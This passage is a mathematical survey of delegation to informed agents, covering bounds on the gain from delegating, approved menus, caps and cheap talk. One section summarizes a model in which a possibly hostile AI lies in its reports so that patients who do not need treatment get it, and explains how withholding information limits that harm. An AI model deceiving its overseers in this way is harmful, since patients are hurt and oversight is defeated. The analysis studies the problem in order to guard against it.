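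Correa and Romero (2021) use this expression in *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum* to show that F/n tends to zero for every fixed distribution with a finite mean. F is the sum of the first n increments, so F/n is their average, and since the increments shrink to zero, the average does too. Peter Downey gave a longer proof in 1990. It follows that no fixed distribution with a finite mean can keep the ratio proportional to n as n grows.

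However, Correa and Romero also prove that for any growth rate slower than n, such as n/log n, some distribution with a finite mean makes F grow at least that fast. If the average of X^p is finite for some p > 1, F grows more slowly than n^(1/p), so payoffs with a finite variance give growth slower than √n.

### What the variance allows

A principal may know the mean and standard deviation of her options but not the whole distribution. In 1954, two papers in the same issue of a statistics journal worked out how large the average of the best of n independent draws can then be. They are Hartley and David (1954), *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, and Gumbel (1954), *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bound is

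F ≤ μ + σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

The proof describes each payoff by its rank u, the fraction of draws that fall below it. Let x(u) be the payoff at rank u. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of n has a rank below u with probability u^n, so its rank has density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. Hence

F − μ = ∫ (x(u) − μ)(n·u^(n−1) − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

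By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product of two functions is at most the product of their root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of x(u) − μ is σ, and that of n·u^(n−1) − 1 is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

For large n the bound on F − B is about σ√(n/2). With a hundred options, the prize example comes fairly near the bound, with a ratio of 63.4 where the bound allows 70.8. Exponential payoffs have a ratio of 5.2 where the bound allows 8.0. Equality requires x(u) − μ to be proportional to n·u^(n−1) − 1, so that most payoffs are a little below average and a few are far above it. This shape changes with n, so no single distribution reaches the bound for every number of options. The bound does not apply to the Pareto row of the table, because payoffs with a tail index of 2 have infinite variance.

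Without independence the bound is higher. Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo (2004), in *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics*, show that identical means and variances then allow F to reach μ + σ√(n − 1) and no more. It gets there when, in each state, one option picked at random pays μ + σ√(n − 1) and all the others pay μ − σ/√(n − 1). The routes of which exactly one is open fit this pattern. For options with different means and variances, Bertsimas and colleagues quote an earlier bound by Terje Aven, which holds however the payoffs depend on each other:

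F − B ≤ √((n − 1)/n × (sum of the options' variances)).

If the principal is nearly certain what each option pays, so that the variances are small, she has little to gain from an agent.

### Why many options may be worth no more than one

A large variance makes a large gain possible but does not guarantee one. If a hundred umbrella stalls in one town all earn the same amount on any given day, an informed agent gains nothing by choosing among them, so F = B however uncertain their earnings are. More often, payoffs are only partly shared. The shared part adds equally to B and F, so only the differences between options contribute to F − B. If payoffs are normally distributed with equal means and variances, a correlation of r between every pair multiplies F − B by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the gain.

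Correlation does not capture every way payoffs can move together. Two uncorrelated options that each pay 99 or 101 with equal probability give B = 100 and F = 100.5. If instead both pay exactly 100 in 99 states out of 100, and each independently pays 90 or 110 with equal probability in the remaining state, the means, standard deviations and correlation are unchanged, but F is only 100.05. If the shock occurs one time in ten thousand, with payoffs of 0 or 200, F drops to 100.005. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (Papadatos, 2014) gives the general construction, which it credits to Bertsimas, Doan, Natarajan and Teo. Whatever the means, variances and correlations, a rare enough common shock brings the average gap between the best and worst payoffs arbitrarily close to the gap between the highest and lowest means. Since F cannot fall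 below B, and the average worst payoff cannot exceed the lowest mean, F − B shrinks to zero as well.

Dependence between payoffs can reduce the gain much more than it can increase it. Suppose each option's own distribution is fixed, but the payoffs can depend on each other in any way. For any value x, let S be the sum of the options' chances of a payoff above x. The chance that at least one payoff exceeds x is at most the smaller of S and 1. If the payoffs are independent, this chance is at least 1 − e^(−S), which is at least 63 per cent of that upper bound. Adding up over all x shows that independent options with non-negative payoffs give at least 63 per cent of the highest F that any dependence could produce.

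For many distributions the difference is smaller than that. *Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) compares the upper tails of the best payoff in the two cases and finds them very close. The best of a hundred exponential payoffs with a mean of 1 averages 5.2 if the payoffs are independent, and the paper's bound implies that it averages at most about 5.6 however they depend on each other.

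A single good option can also leave the agent with little to add. When payoffs are non-negative, F is at most B plus the means of all the other options, so if those means add up to a tenth of B, delegation can raise the principal's payoff by at most a tenth. Suppose the prize example also includes a safe option that always pays 0.5. With ten prize options, B rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and F rises from 0.65 to 0.83, so the ratio drops from 6.5 to 1.65. With a hundred prize options, the ratio drops from 63.4 to 1.63. It can't exceed 2 however many prize options there are, because no option ever pays more than 1. A principal with a decent safe option therefore won't see the large ratios in the table, although the agent still adds 0.33 to her payoff when there are ten prize options.

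### When to subtract instead of dividing

The ceiling of n depends on payoffs never being negative. For example, suppose there are two equally likely states and two options. In each state one option pays 10 and the other pays −9, and the options swap payoffs between states. Each option pays 0.5 on average, while an informed agent gets 10 every time, so the ratio is 20 with only two options. The first step of the proof fails because the highest payoff in each state, 10, is greater than the sum of the payoffs, 1.

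The ratio F/B is undefined when B is zero and misleading when B is negative. If the 10 is replaced by 8, B is −0.5, F is 8, and the ratio is −16. If the bad outcome is then changed from −9 to −100, B falls to −46, F is still 8, and the ratio is about −0.17, even though the gain from delegating has risen from 8.5 to 54. If both averages are negative, say B = −2 and F = −1, the ratio is 1/2 even though delegating helps the principal. The difference F − B avoids these problems, and it stays the same if a constant is added to every payoff.

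For n normal payoffs with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ, F − B is at most σ√(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. To prove it, measure each payoff from the mean, so that F − B is the average of the highest deviation. Let t be any positive number. The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential, so

exp(t(F − B)) ≤ E[exp(t × highest deviation)] ≤ n × exp(t²σ²/2).

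The last step replaces the largest term with the sum of all n terms, each of which has mean exp(t²σ²/2) for a normal distribution. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives F − B ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2, and setting t = √(2 ln n)/σ makes the right-hand side σ√(2 ln n). The proof doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for correlated payoffs.

For independent payoffs this is also the correct leading term, though the approach to it is slow. *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022), a paper on machine learning, derives the next terms for σ = 1:

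F − B ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) + 0.577/√(2 ln n).

With a hundred options, the leading term alone gives 3.03 and the longer formula gives 2.56, while the true value is 2.51. The gain is 1.54 standard deviations for ten options, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in the number of options adds less than the one before. A principal with ten options gains more from doubling the spread of her payoffs than from increasing the number of options to a hundred.

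### A recommendation nobody checks

All these figures are for an agent who wants what the principal wants. In Proposition 4.3, Hajiaghayi and colleagues give an example in which the agent has preferences of his own and the option the principal takes unchecked is worth almost n times B. There are n independent options, each worth 1 to the principal with a small probability ε and otherwise 0, so B = ε. The agent sees every payoff and names one option, i. The principal then inspects all the other options at no cost. If they are all worth 0, she takes i without inspecting it, and otherwise she takes nothing.

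Suppose exactly one option pays. If the agent names it, she takes it and he gets whatever it is worth to him, which in their model is never negative. If he names another, she finds the paying option among those she inspects and takes nothing, so he gets 0. He therefore names the paying option, whichever he would have liked best. (In their model, the agent breaks ties in her favour.) If no option pays, she gets 0 whatever he says, and if two or more pay, she always finds one and walks away. Her payoff is the chance that exactly one option pays, nε(1 − ε)^(n−1), and dividing by B gives

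n(1 − ε)^(n−1),

which tends to n as ε tends to 0. For ten options the ratio is 9.1 when ε is 1/100 and 3.9 when it is 1/10. The corresponding values of F/B are 9.6 and 6.5, higher because F also counts the states in which several options pay.

The proposition is about a method of proof. Nobody would recommend the procedure itself, because a principal who can inspect every other option for free could inspect the last one too and get F without an agent. In search problems without an agent, options taken unchecked never contribute more than B, and earlier proofs relied on that limit. Hajiaghayi and colleagues use the example to show that, with one agent's signal, the contribution can exceed B by a factor of order n.

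The inspections also keep the agent honest. He names the paying option only because the principal would otherwise find it and take nothing. If she took whatever he named without inspecting, an agent who always preferred the first option would name it in every state, and her expected payoff would fall back to ε.

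## Biased agents choosing from an approved list

A principal often cannot check what the agent tells her about the options. Hajiaghayi and Shin give government policy as an example, because a decision may come up only once and verifying the adviser's account may cost too much. She can still decide beforehand which options the agent may pick.

### What each departure gains or costs

Let i be the best fixed option, and put it on the menu with some others. If the agent picks option g(s) in state s, which has probability p_s, then

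D − B = Σ p_s × (X_g(s) − X_i), summed over the states s.

If the agent chooses the same option i that the principal would have picked alone, delegating adds nothing in that state. The gain from delegating is therefore the average effect on the principal's payoff of the agent choosing something other than i, and his bias matters only by changing when he does so.

If the menu holds just i and one other option j, he departs in the states where he prefers j, so

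D − B = P(he prefers j) × E[X_j − X_i | he prefers j].

Approving j alongside i therefore helps exactly when j gives the principal a higher average payoff than i in the states where the agent prefers j. The average payoff of j over all states doesn't matter. Suppose the traveller has approved the right-hand route and is considering adding the left, and each is equally likely to be open. A guide with a commission of 0.3 prefers left only when it is open, so adding it raises the traveller's payoff by 1 in half the states. A guide with a commission of 1.2 prefers left in every state, so adding it doesn't change the traveller's average payoff. If the right-hand route were open 70 per cent of the time, adding left would lower that average by 0.4.

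If the principal knows the agent's biases, she can safely add some options to the list. The agent prefers j to i only if X_j + b_j is at least X_i + b_i. If b_j is no greater than b_i, then X_j must be at least X_i, so she never loses by the switch. She can therefore approve her best fixed option and every option with no more bias, and be sure of at least B, however the payoffs depend on each other. For example, a firm whose best fixed purchase costs 500 can also approve all the cheaper machines, since a specialist who does not pay will choose a cheaper one only if its quality is at least as high.

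A principal who tests one addition at a time can miss a good list. Suppose a safe option always gives her 5, and two others give her 9 and 0 in one state and 0 and 9 in the other, with the states equally likely. The agent likes the safe option least, and of the other two he prefers whichever gives her 9. If she adds only one of them to the safe option, he always takes it and she averages 4.5. If she adds both, she always gets 9.

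### Three machines and a budget

The specialist who picks equipment for a firm, caring about quality and not price, gives a compact example of how much the composition of the list matters. Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Delegation*, work it out for three machines and three equally likely kinds of job. (Three of the five authors also wrote *Simple Delegated Choice*.)

| Machine | Price | Quality for jobs 1, 2, 3 | Payoff to the firm for jobs 1, 2, 3 | Firm's average |
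|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1 | 2, 5, 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 10/3 |
| Middling | 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 1, 3, 4 | 8/3 |
| Dear | 4 | 7, 4, 6 | 3, 0, 2 | 5/3 |

The best fixed purchase is the cheap machine, so B is 10/3. If the specialist can choose freely, it buys the expensive machine for job 1 and the mid-priced one for jobs 2 and 3. Compared with always buying the cheap machine, the firm gains 2 on job 1 and loses 1 on each of the other two, so its average is still 10/3.

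If the firm removes the middling machine from the list, the specialist still takes the expensive one for job 1, where it is worth its price, and the cheap one for job 2. He rates the two equally for job 3, and if he breaks the tie in the firm's favour, the firm gets 3, 4 and 5. Its average of 4 equals F, for a gain ratio of 1.2. The machine worth adding has the lowest average, because the specialist wants it mainly when the firm does. The middling machine has a better average but appeals to him on every job.

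That result depends on the tie. If the specialist even slightly preferred the expensive machine for job 3, the list of two would yield only 3 on average, and no list would beat 10/3.

A firm would more naturally set a budget than exclude a mid-priced machine. Budgets of 1, 3 and 4 give the firm 10/3, 8/3 and 10/3, so here no budget does better than naming the cheap machine. A budget is a threshold rule because the specialist's bias towards each machine equals its price, so any budget that allows the expensive machine also allows the mid-priced one.

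### When no list helps

Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues also identify a case in which delegation does not help the principal. If, for each option, the two parties' payoffs add up to the same total in every state, the best menu contains only one option. This holds even if the total differs between options.

The proof compares the agent's choices from any menu with a lottery that ignores the state and picks each option a with probability q_a, the overall probability that the agent picks a. The agent chooses what he likes best in every state, so on average he does at least as well as under the lottery. His choices and the lottery select each option with the same overall probability, so the two parties' joint payoff is the same under both, and the principal loses whatever the agent gains over the lottery. Her payoff from the lottery is a weighted average of her payoffs from the fixed options,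 so it cannot exceed B. Therefore D cannot exceed B either.

The guide who wants the traveller lost is an example, since he gets 1 whenever she gets 0. If the total for each option varies by at most δ between states, the same proof shows that D is at most B + δ. A small shared interest in the state can therefore bring only a small gain.

The theorem also holds if a weighted sum of the payoffs is constant, including when the principal's own payoff from each option never varies. In an example from the same paper, a law firm can take one of three cases, which pay it 2, 4 and 5. Its lawyers also bear the effort, and only they know how much each case will take. If they can choose freely, they take the second-best-paid case when the best-paid one is laborious, which happens in one state out of three, so the firm averages 4.67 instead of 5. The lawyers' information can't help the firm because its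 payoff from each case is fixed.

The result depends on the agent having to take the one option left. Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues show that when the agent has an outside option the principal cannot forbid, finding the best list becomes as hard as it is with no restriction on payoffs.

### Preferences too strong for the payoffs to matter

An agent's bias may outweigh the interest he shares with the principal in the state. In their version of the prize example in *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh and colleagues give option i a bias of i. Moving up one place on the list is then worth 1 to the agent, slightly more than any prize, so he takes the highest-numbered option on any menu. Every menu therefore gives the principal the same payoff as one fixed option, and D/B stays at 1 while F/B grows with n.

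When biases are weaker, delegation keeps part of the gain. Suppose the prize is worth exactly 1 and the biases of neighbouring options differ by a fixed step. The agent will choose an option that yields the prize over the most biased option on the menu only if its bias is less than 1 lower. With ten options and a step of 0.1, all ten are close enough, and D equals F. With a step of 0.3, at most four are close enough, so D is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 0.34, and the gain ratio is 3.4. With a step of 0.6, only two are close enough, and the ratio is 1.9. With a step above 1, the ratio is 1. In this example, the gain grows with the number of options whose biases are within 1 of each other, and the other options add nothing.

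### What a threshold rule can guarantee

Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that the best threshold on bias guarantees at least a third of D, provided that the principal knows the biases and the values are independent and never negative.

The proof splits D into two parts. Let u be the highest bias on the best menu. The agent can always get at least u by taking the most biased option, so whichever option k he picks, X_k + b_k is at least u. The principal's payoff X_k is therefore the sum of two nonnegative amounts, a *bias difference* u − b_k and a *surplus* X_k − (u − b_k). Their averages are T and S, respectively, so D = S + T.

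Approving every option with a bias of at most u guarantees the principal at least the surplus, S. This list contains every option in the best menu, so the agent gets at least as much as he would from that menu, which is at least X_k + b_k. Because the option he chooses has a bias of at most u, the principal gets at least X_k + b_k − u, which equals S.

A lower threshold, t = u − T/2, secures T/2, but it can admit tempting options that the best menu excluded. Because values are independent, the proof can fix the values of these extra options at the combination worst for the principal, and she does at least as well in reality. With those values fixed, the agent always likes the same extra option best. Let w be its value to him.

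If w is at least u, the agent always gets at least u from an option whose bias is at most t, so the principal always gets at least u − t = T/2. If w is less than u, the extra options never draw the agent away from a choice he would have made from the best menu, so the principal keeps the bias difference on every such choice with a bias of at most t. The choices that the threshold rules out each had a bias difference below T/2, so together they made up less than half of T.

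One threshold thus secures S and another secures T/2. The better of the two gets at least a third of S + T.

The guarantee of a third cannot be improved, because decoys can spoil every threshold. Suppose three useful options have biases of 0, 0.99 and 1. The first and last are each worth 1 to the principal with probability 0.01, and the middle one is always worth 0.01. Khodabakhsh and colleagues choose the exact values so that an agent offered only these three picks an option worth 1 when there is one and otherwise picks the middle option, which gives the principal almost 0.03 on average. They then add a decoy with a bias just below each of the two higher ones. The first decoy is worth only 0.01, but the agent slightly prefers it to the first option even when that option is worth 1. The second is worth almost nothing, but the agent prefers it to the middle option. Any threshold that admits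 a higher-bias option also admits the decoy just below it, and no threshold gives the principal more than about 0.01.

The guarantee still holds if the agent has an outside option of fixed value, but it fails if that value is random, as when a customer may find a bargain elsewhere. In an example with ten useful options, the best list yields about 0.65 and the best threshold about 0.19, and the ratio between them grows in proportion to the number of options. But the largest payoff in that example is a billion, and the agent hardly ever takes it. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that thresholds do badly only in such cases. If ρ is the largest possible payoff divided by the best list's average, the best threshold is worse than the best list by at most a factor of order log ρ / log log ρ.

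The guarantee also fails when values are correlated. Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues describe seven equally likely states and three useful options. One pays 8 in the first state, another pays 4 in each of the next two, and the last pays 2 in each of the remaining four. Each averages 8/7. A list of just these three gets the best payoff in every state and averages 24/7, a gain ratio of 3. Adding two decoys with intermediate biases limits every threshold to an average of about 2, a ratio of 1.75. With k useful options and 2^k − 1 states, the best list averages k times as much as the best single option, while no threshold averages quite twice as much. The general guarantee for correlated values allows a shortfall of up to 4 log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the least likely state.

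### Finding the best list

With 30 options there are over a billion possible lists, too many for a principal to try. Khodabakhsh, Liu and colleagues prove that no shortcut works in general, and their construction also shows how widely the gain from delegating can vary.

Suppose exactly one of N routes is open, each equally likely, and some pairs of routes are linked. The guide gets 1 from taking the open route, 2 from taking any route linked to it, and nothing from any other route. If the traveller approves a set of routes with no links among them, he takes the open route whenever it is on her list. If she approves two linked routes, he takes a wrong route whenever either is open. The best list is therefore the largest set of routes with no links among them, and since B is 1/N, the gain ratio equals the size of that set. The ratio is 1 if every pair is linked and N if no pair is.

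Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of N^0.99 of the size of the largest unlinked set in a network. Naming a single route already comes within a factor of N. So for arbitrary preferences, no fast method can guarantee the principal a much better result than not delegating.

The problem is easier when the biases are known and the values are independent, but Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that finding the exact best list is still NP-hard, because a fast method for finding it could also decide whether a collection of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. When the values are correlated, even getting within a certain constant factor of the best result is NP-hard.

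For independent values, *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that secures any chosen share of D below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent. For each fixed share, its running time grows only as a power of the number of options.

The method relies on a property of the best menu called *utility alignment*. On the 10 per cent of occasions when the agent does worst, for instance, the principal's average payoff is at most twice her overall average, D, so those occasions contribute at most 20 per cent of D.

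To see why, let U be the agent's payoff at the top of that range and X the principal's average payoff within it. Call an option mild if its bias is at most U − X/2. When the agent gets no more than U, any option that is not mild pays the principal less than X/2, so the mild ones must contribute at least half of X. Suppose the principal offers only the mild options. When the agent gets more than U from them, she gets more than U − (U − X/2) = X/2. When he gets less, she still averages at least X/2 because of independence. The mild list is therefore worth at least X/2, and the best menu is worth at least as much.

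The algorithm can therefore handle the agent's bad outcomes imprecisely. Among his good outcomes, he rarely finds two options almost equally appealing, so rounding his payoffs seldom changes his choice. Bowers and colleagues extend the method to random biases and to outside options, under a weaker form of alignment in which the agent's worst 1 per cent of outcomes can account for up to 40 per cent of the principal's payoff.

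The method is far from practical. It sorts the agent's payoffs into M bins, and by the paper's formula, M must reach about 45 before the guarantee exceeds the one-third that a simple threshold gives. With that many bins, the paper's bound on the running time grows as the 91st power of the number of options.

### A better-informed agent can be worse

With only two options, the principal has little to compute and only needs to decide whether to delegate. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or passes the case to an agent with private information. The example is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment and social workers decide many of the cases. A social worker may have information unavailable to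 the algorithm, but may investigate too rarely because investigating is a burden to him.

Xu's model has two states and an agent whose private signal takes one of two values. The principal and the agent each switch from one action to the other when the probability of the second state passes their own cutoff, so they disagree when it lies between the two cutoffs. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better for the principal than acting alone if and only if one value of the signal puts the agent's belief below both cutoffs and the other puts it above both. In that case, the agent always takes the action the principal would have chosen had she seen the signal.

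Suppose an investigation is worth 0.7 to the principal if the child is at risk and −0.3 if not, so she wants one whenever the probability of risk is above 0.3. The worker investigates only when that probability is above 0.6. After the algorithm's prediction, the probability is 0.7, and she can get an expected payoff of 0.4 by ordering an investigation herself. The table shows her expected payoff if the worker decides instead.

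| The worker's own information | His possible beliefs | Principal's payoff if he decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Slight | 0.65 or 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.2 or 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Complete | 0 or 1 | 0.49 |

A moderately informed worker is worse for her than an ignorant one. His information is good enough that he chooses not to investigate at 0.5, where she would still want to, but not good enough to find cases where she would agree to stop. Xu proves that this can happen whenever both parties initially favour the action that the agent likes less. A principal who is free to keep the decision cannot be hurt by this, since she still has her 0.4, but a rule that forces her to delegate takes away that protection. Xu reads the EU's requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI systems as such a rule. That is a strong reading, since a person can oversee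 a system without making every decision. Xu also proves that more disagreement between the parties never helps her.

With only two signals, delegation helps the principal only if she agrees with the agent after each one. But if there are three signals and his belief is equally likely to end up at 0.05, 0.5 or 0.95, she gets 0.2 by always investigating and about 0.217 by delegating, although she disagrees with him at 0.5. In general, his departures from her best fixed choice must benefit her on average.

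### When the principal does not know the bias

So far the principal has known what the agent wants, but Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which she does not. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she can open it or leave it shut. Opening it pays 2 on average, and leaving it shut pays 0. The agent learns one of the two amounts that the box does not hold. If he shared her aims, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, and the two are equally likely. If he values it at 4 more, he always opens the box, and she gets 2 on average. If he values it at 3 less, he leaves it shut too often, and she gets 1.83. Delegating is therefore worth 1.92 to her on average, so she should open the box herself and get 2.

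The starkest uncertainty is between an agent who shares her aims and one who wants to hurt her. Let α be the probability that he is hostile, and W her average payoff when he takes the worst available option in every state. Giving him a free choice is worth (1 − α)F + αW, which is more than B when

α < (F − B)/(F − W).

With two routes, the traveller does better following the guide than choosing alone as long as the probability that he is hostile is below 1/2. With a hundred routes, of which exactly one is open, that limit rises to 99/100. Even if the guide is 95 per cent likely to be hostile, following him gets her there one time in twenty, compared with one in a hundred on her own. A principal has little to lose by delegating when all her fixed options are poor and her payoff cannot fall below zero.

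The principal has more to lose when the agent can do harm. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who uses an AI to decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer cannot tell whether the AI is aligned with her or hostile, but she chooses what information about patients it gets. The AI then reports how that information relates to the need for treatment, and the designer treats every group in which at least half the patients need it according to the report. The report must agree with the designer's own records, such as the overall share of patients who need treatment. Withholding information is like shortening a menu, since it limits how many patients' treatment the AI can influence.

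Suppose 25 per cent of patients need the treatment. Without more information, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. If the AI gets an attribute that marks out 25 per cent of patients, an aligned AI may be able to show that exactly these patients need treatment, for a payoff of 0.25. A hostile AI may get the marked group treated when none of them needs it, for a payoff of −0.25. It cannot get the other 75 per cent treated, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which is 37.5 per cent of all patients. An attribute that marks out only 1 per cent of patients limits both the benefit and the harm to 0.01. The potential benefit and harm are equal at every size, so the designer should give the AI an attribute that marks out the full 25 per cent if the AI is less than half likely to be hostile, and otherwise no attribute.

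If 40 per cent of patients need treatment, a hostile AI has another way to lie. Suppose an attribute splits patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and everyone in the smaller group needs treatment. The AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. This fits the overall figure of 40 per cent, so the designer treats the larger group and gets a payoff of −0.6, compared with 0.4 in the best case. An attribute that marks out just under a fifth of patients prevents this lie, and the designer can then gain or lose only about 0.2. The designer does best with the 40/60 split if the AI is less than one third likely to be hostile, with the attribute that marks out just under a fifth if the probability is between one third and one half, and with no information if it is higher.

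These limits are generous to the AI because Fudenberg and Liang weigh the worst case against a best case in which the attribute also predicts need perfectly. A designer who suspects that the attribute may be useless should require a lower probability of hostility, since an aligned AI could do little good with a useless attribute and a hostile one could still do harm.

With several groups of patients, the designer should withdraw trust in the AI one group at a time. In one example, 65 per cent of one group needs treatment and 52 per cent of another. By the paper's formula, the designer should start hedging in the first group once the probability that the AI is hostile reaches 0.125, because marking out 30 per cent of patients instead of 35 gives up little and rules out the worse lie. In the second group, ruling out that lie means marking out only 4 per cent of patients instead of 48, so hedging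 is not worthwhile until the probability reaches about 0.48.

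## Biased agents choosing a point in a range

Many delegated decisions concern an amount, such as a budget or a tariff. The principal can set a ceiling, set a floor or rule out a range in the middle. In the standard model, the state θ is the amount she would choose if she could see it, but only the agent sees it. When he chooses a, she loses (a − θ)² and he loses (a − θ − b)², so he always wants an amount higher than her ideal by a constant b.

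The agent's payoff equals the principal's plus 2ba, apart from terms that don't depend on the amount a. Each extra unit is therefore worth 2b more to the agent than to the principal. Because bias increases with the amount, a ceiling on the amount is a threshold rule.

F is zero here and B is negative, so the comparisons that follow use her average loss instead of the gain ratio.

### Free choice, a fixed amount and a cap

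An agent who may pick any number picks θ + b, where θ is the state and b is his bias, so the principal loses b² in every state. If she fixes the number herself, her best choice is the average state, and her average loss is the variance of θ. Letting the agent choose freely is therefore better for her than the best fixed number exactly when b² is smaller than the variance.

Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best fixed amount is 1/2, with an average loss of 1/12, so letting the agent choose freely is better only if b is below about 0.289.

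She can improve on both by capping the amount at some c. The agent takes θ + b in the states below c − b and takes c in all the others. Her average loss is

b²(c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³)/3.

The first term is the constant loss of b² in the low states, and the second is the total of (c − θ)² over the rest. The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is negative below c = 1 − b and positive just above it. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, and for b up to 1/2 her average loss is

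b² − (4/3)b³.

This cap binds when θ is above 1 − 2b, where the average state is 1 − b. So the best cap is the amount the principal would pick herself if she knew only that the cap was binding. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the same condition for many other distributions.

| Bias b | Loss with best fixed amount | Loss with free choice | Best cap | Loss with best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
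| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

When the agent's bias b is 0.1, nearly all the gain over a fixed amount comes from letting the agent choose, and a cap adds little. At b = 0.3, free choice is worse than a fixed amount, but letting the agent choose up to a cap of 0.7 makes the loss about a third smaller than with a fixed amount. At b = 0.5, even the best cap does no better than a fixed amount.

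Some delegation helps the principal at every b below 1/2. Suppose she fixes the amount at 1/2 and then allows the agent to go lower. He does so only when his ideal, θ + b, is below 1/2. His choice then misses her ideal, θ, by b, whereas 1/2 would have missed it by more than b, so she gains whenever he goes lower. When b reaches 1/2, he never wants to go lower. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) uses the mirror image of this argument for a principal who wants higher amounts than the agent does.

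### Asking for advice instead

Both free choice and the cap require the principal to commit. Without commitment, she can only listen to the agent and then do what she thinks best. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of nonbinding advice, or *cheap talk*, in 1982.

When b = 0.1, the agent in the most informative equilibrium says only whether θ is below or above 0.3, and the principal responds with the average state in each case, 0.15 or 0.65. At θ = 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to lie in any state. Her average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. This is much lower than the 0.083 loss from the best fixed option, but about three times the 0.01 loss from letting him choose freely.

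When the agent's bias b is 1/4 or more, the principal learns nothing from its advice. When b is just below 1/4, the agent can send two distinct messages and her loss is 1/48 + b², which is more than the b² she loses by letting it choose freely. Smaller biases allow more messages, but free choice still gives her a smaller loss. In the uniform model, free choice beats advice whenever b is below 0.289.

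Wouter Dessein proved more generally, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), that a principal does better by delegating than by listening to the agent and then deciding, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform model, doubling the width of the range of possible states doubles the bias at which letting the agent choose freely stops being worthwhile. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the agent usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

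He shows that the principal sometimes does best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose b = 0.3 and the intermediary's bias is 0.15. The agent's preferences are then only 0.15 away from the intermediary's, so the agent can credibly say whether θ is above 0.2. The intermediary picks 0.75 if it is and 0.25 if not, and the principal loses about 0.066 on average. She would lose 0.090 if the agent chose freely and 0.083 if she fixed the amount herself. If she can commit to a cap of 0.7, however, she loses only 0.054.

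### When one unbroken range is best

A cap leaves the agent with a single unbroken range. Suppose the principal also deletes the amounts within δ of some number x inside that range. If his ideal amount is in the lower half of the gap, he now takes x − δ, a shift in the direction she prefers, and if it is in the upper half, he takes x + δ, a shift in the wrong direction. If θ is uniform, the two shifts cancel out on average, but his choices now vary around his ideal, and with squared losses this variation raises her average loss by 2δ³/3.

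If states in the lower half of the gap are more likely than those in the upper half, the helpful shift happens more often. For a narrow gap, the change in her loss is proportional to f + bf′, where f is the probability density of the state and f′ is its slope. A narrow gap therefore helps only where the density falls steeply, by more than a factor of e (about 2.7) over a distance of b. Ball and Gao use the same condition. If the density never falls that steeply and b is not too large, the best of all possible menus is a single range with a cap.

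Holmström had proved this for the uniform case. Alonso and Matouschek later found the exact condition for squared losses and any pattern of bias, and Amador and Bagwell went beyond squared losses. They show that a cap is best in a broad range of settings if the agent's bias towards higher amounts does not depend on what he knows, the density never falls, and his payoff never curves more than twice as sharply as the principal's.

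Amador and Bagwell apply this to trade agreements, where the importing government is the agent. It alone knows how hard its industries are pressing for protection, and it ignores the harm its tariffs do abroad. Under their conditions, the agreement that maximises the governments' joint welfare sets a maximum tariff and lets each government go lower. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs, and many charge less than the maximum, as the model predicts for governments under little pressure. The gap is large enough that, by an estimate Amador and Bagwell cite, world trade would fall by 9.9 per cent if the major economies raised their tariffs to the maximum.

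The best range also depends on what the agent could do without the principal. In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe (2025) find that the principal gives an agent with a constant bias more discretion when the agent has better outside options.

### When a gap is better

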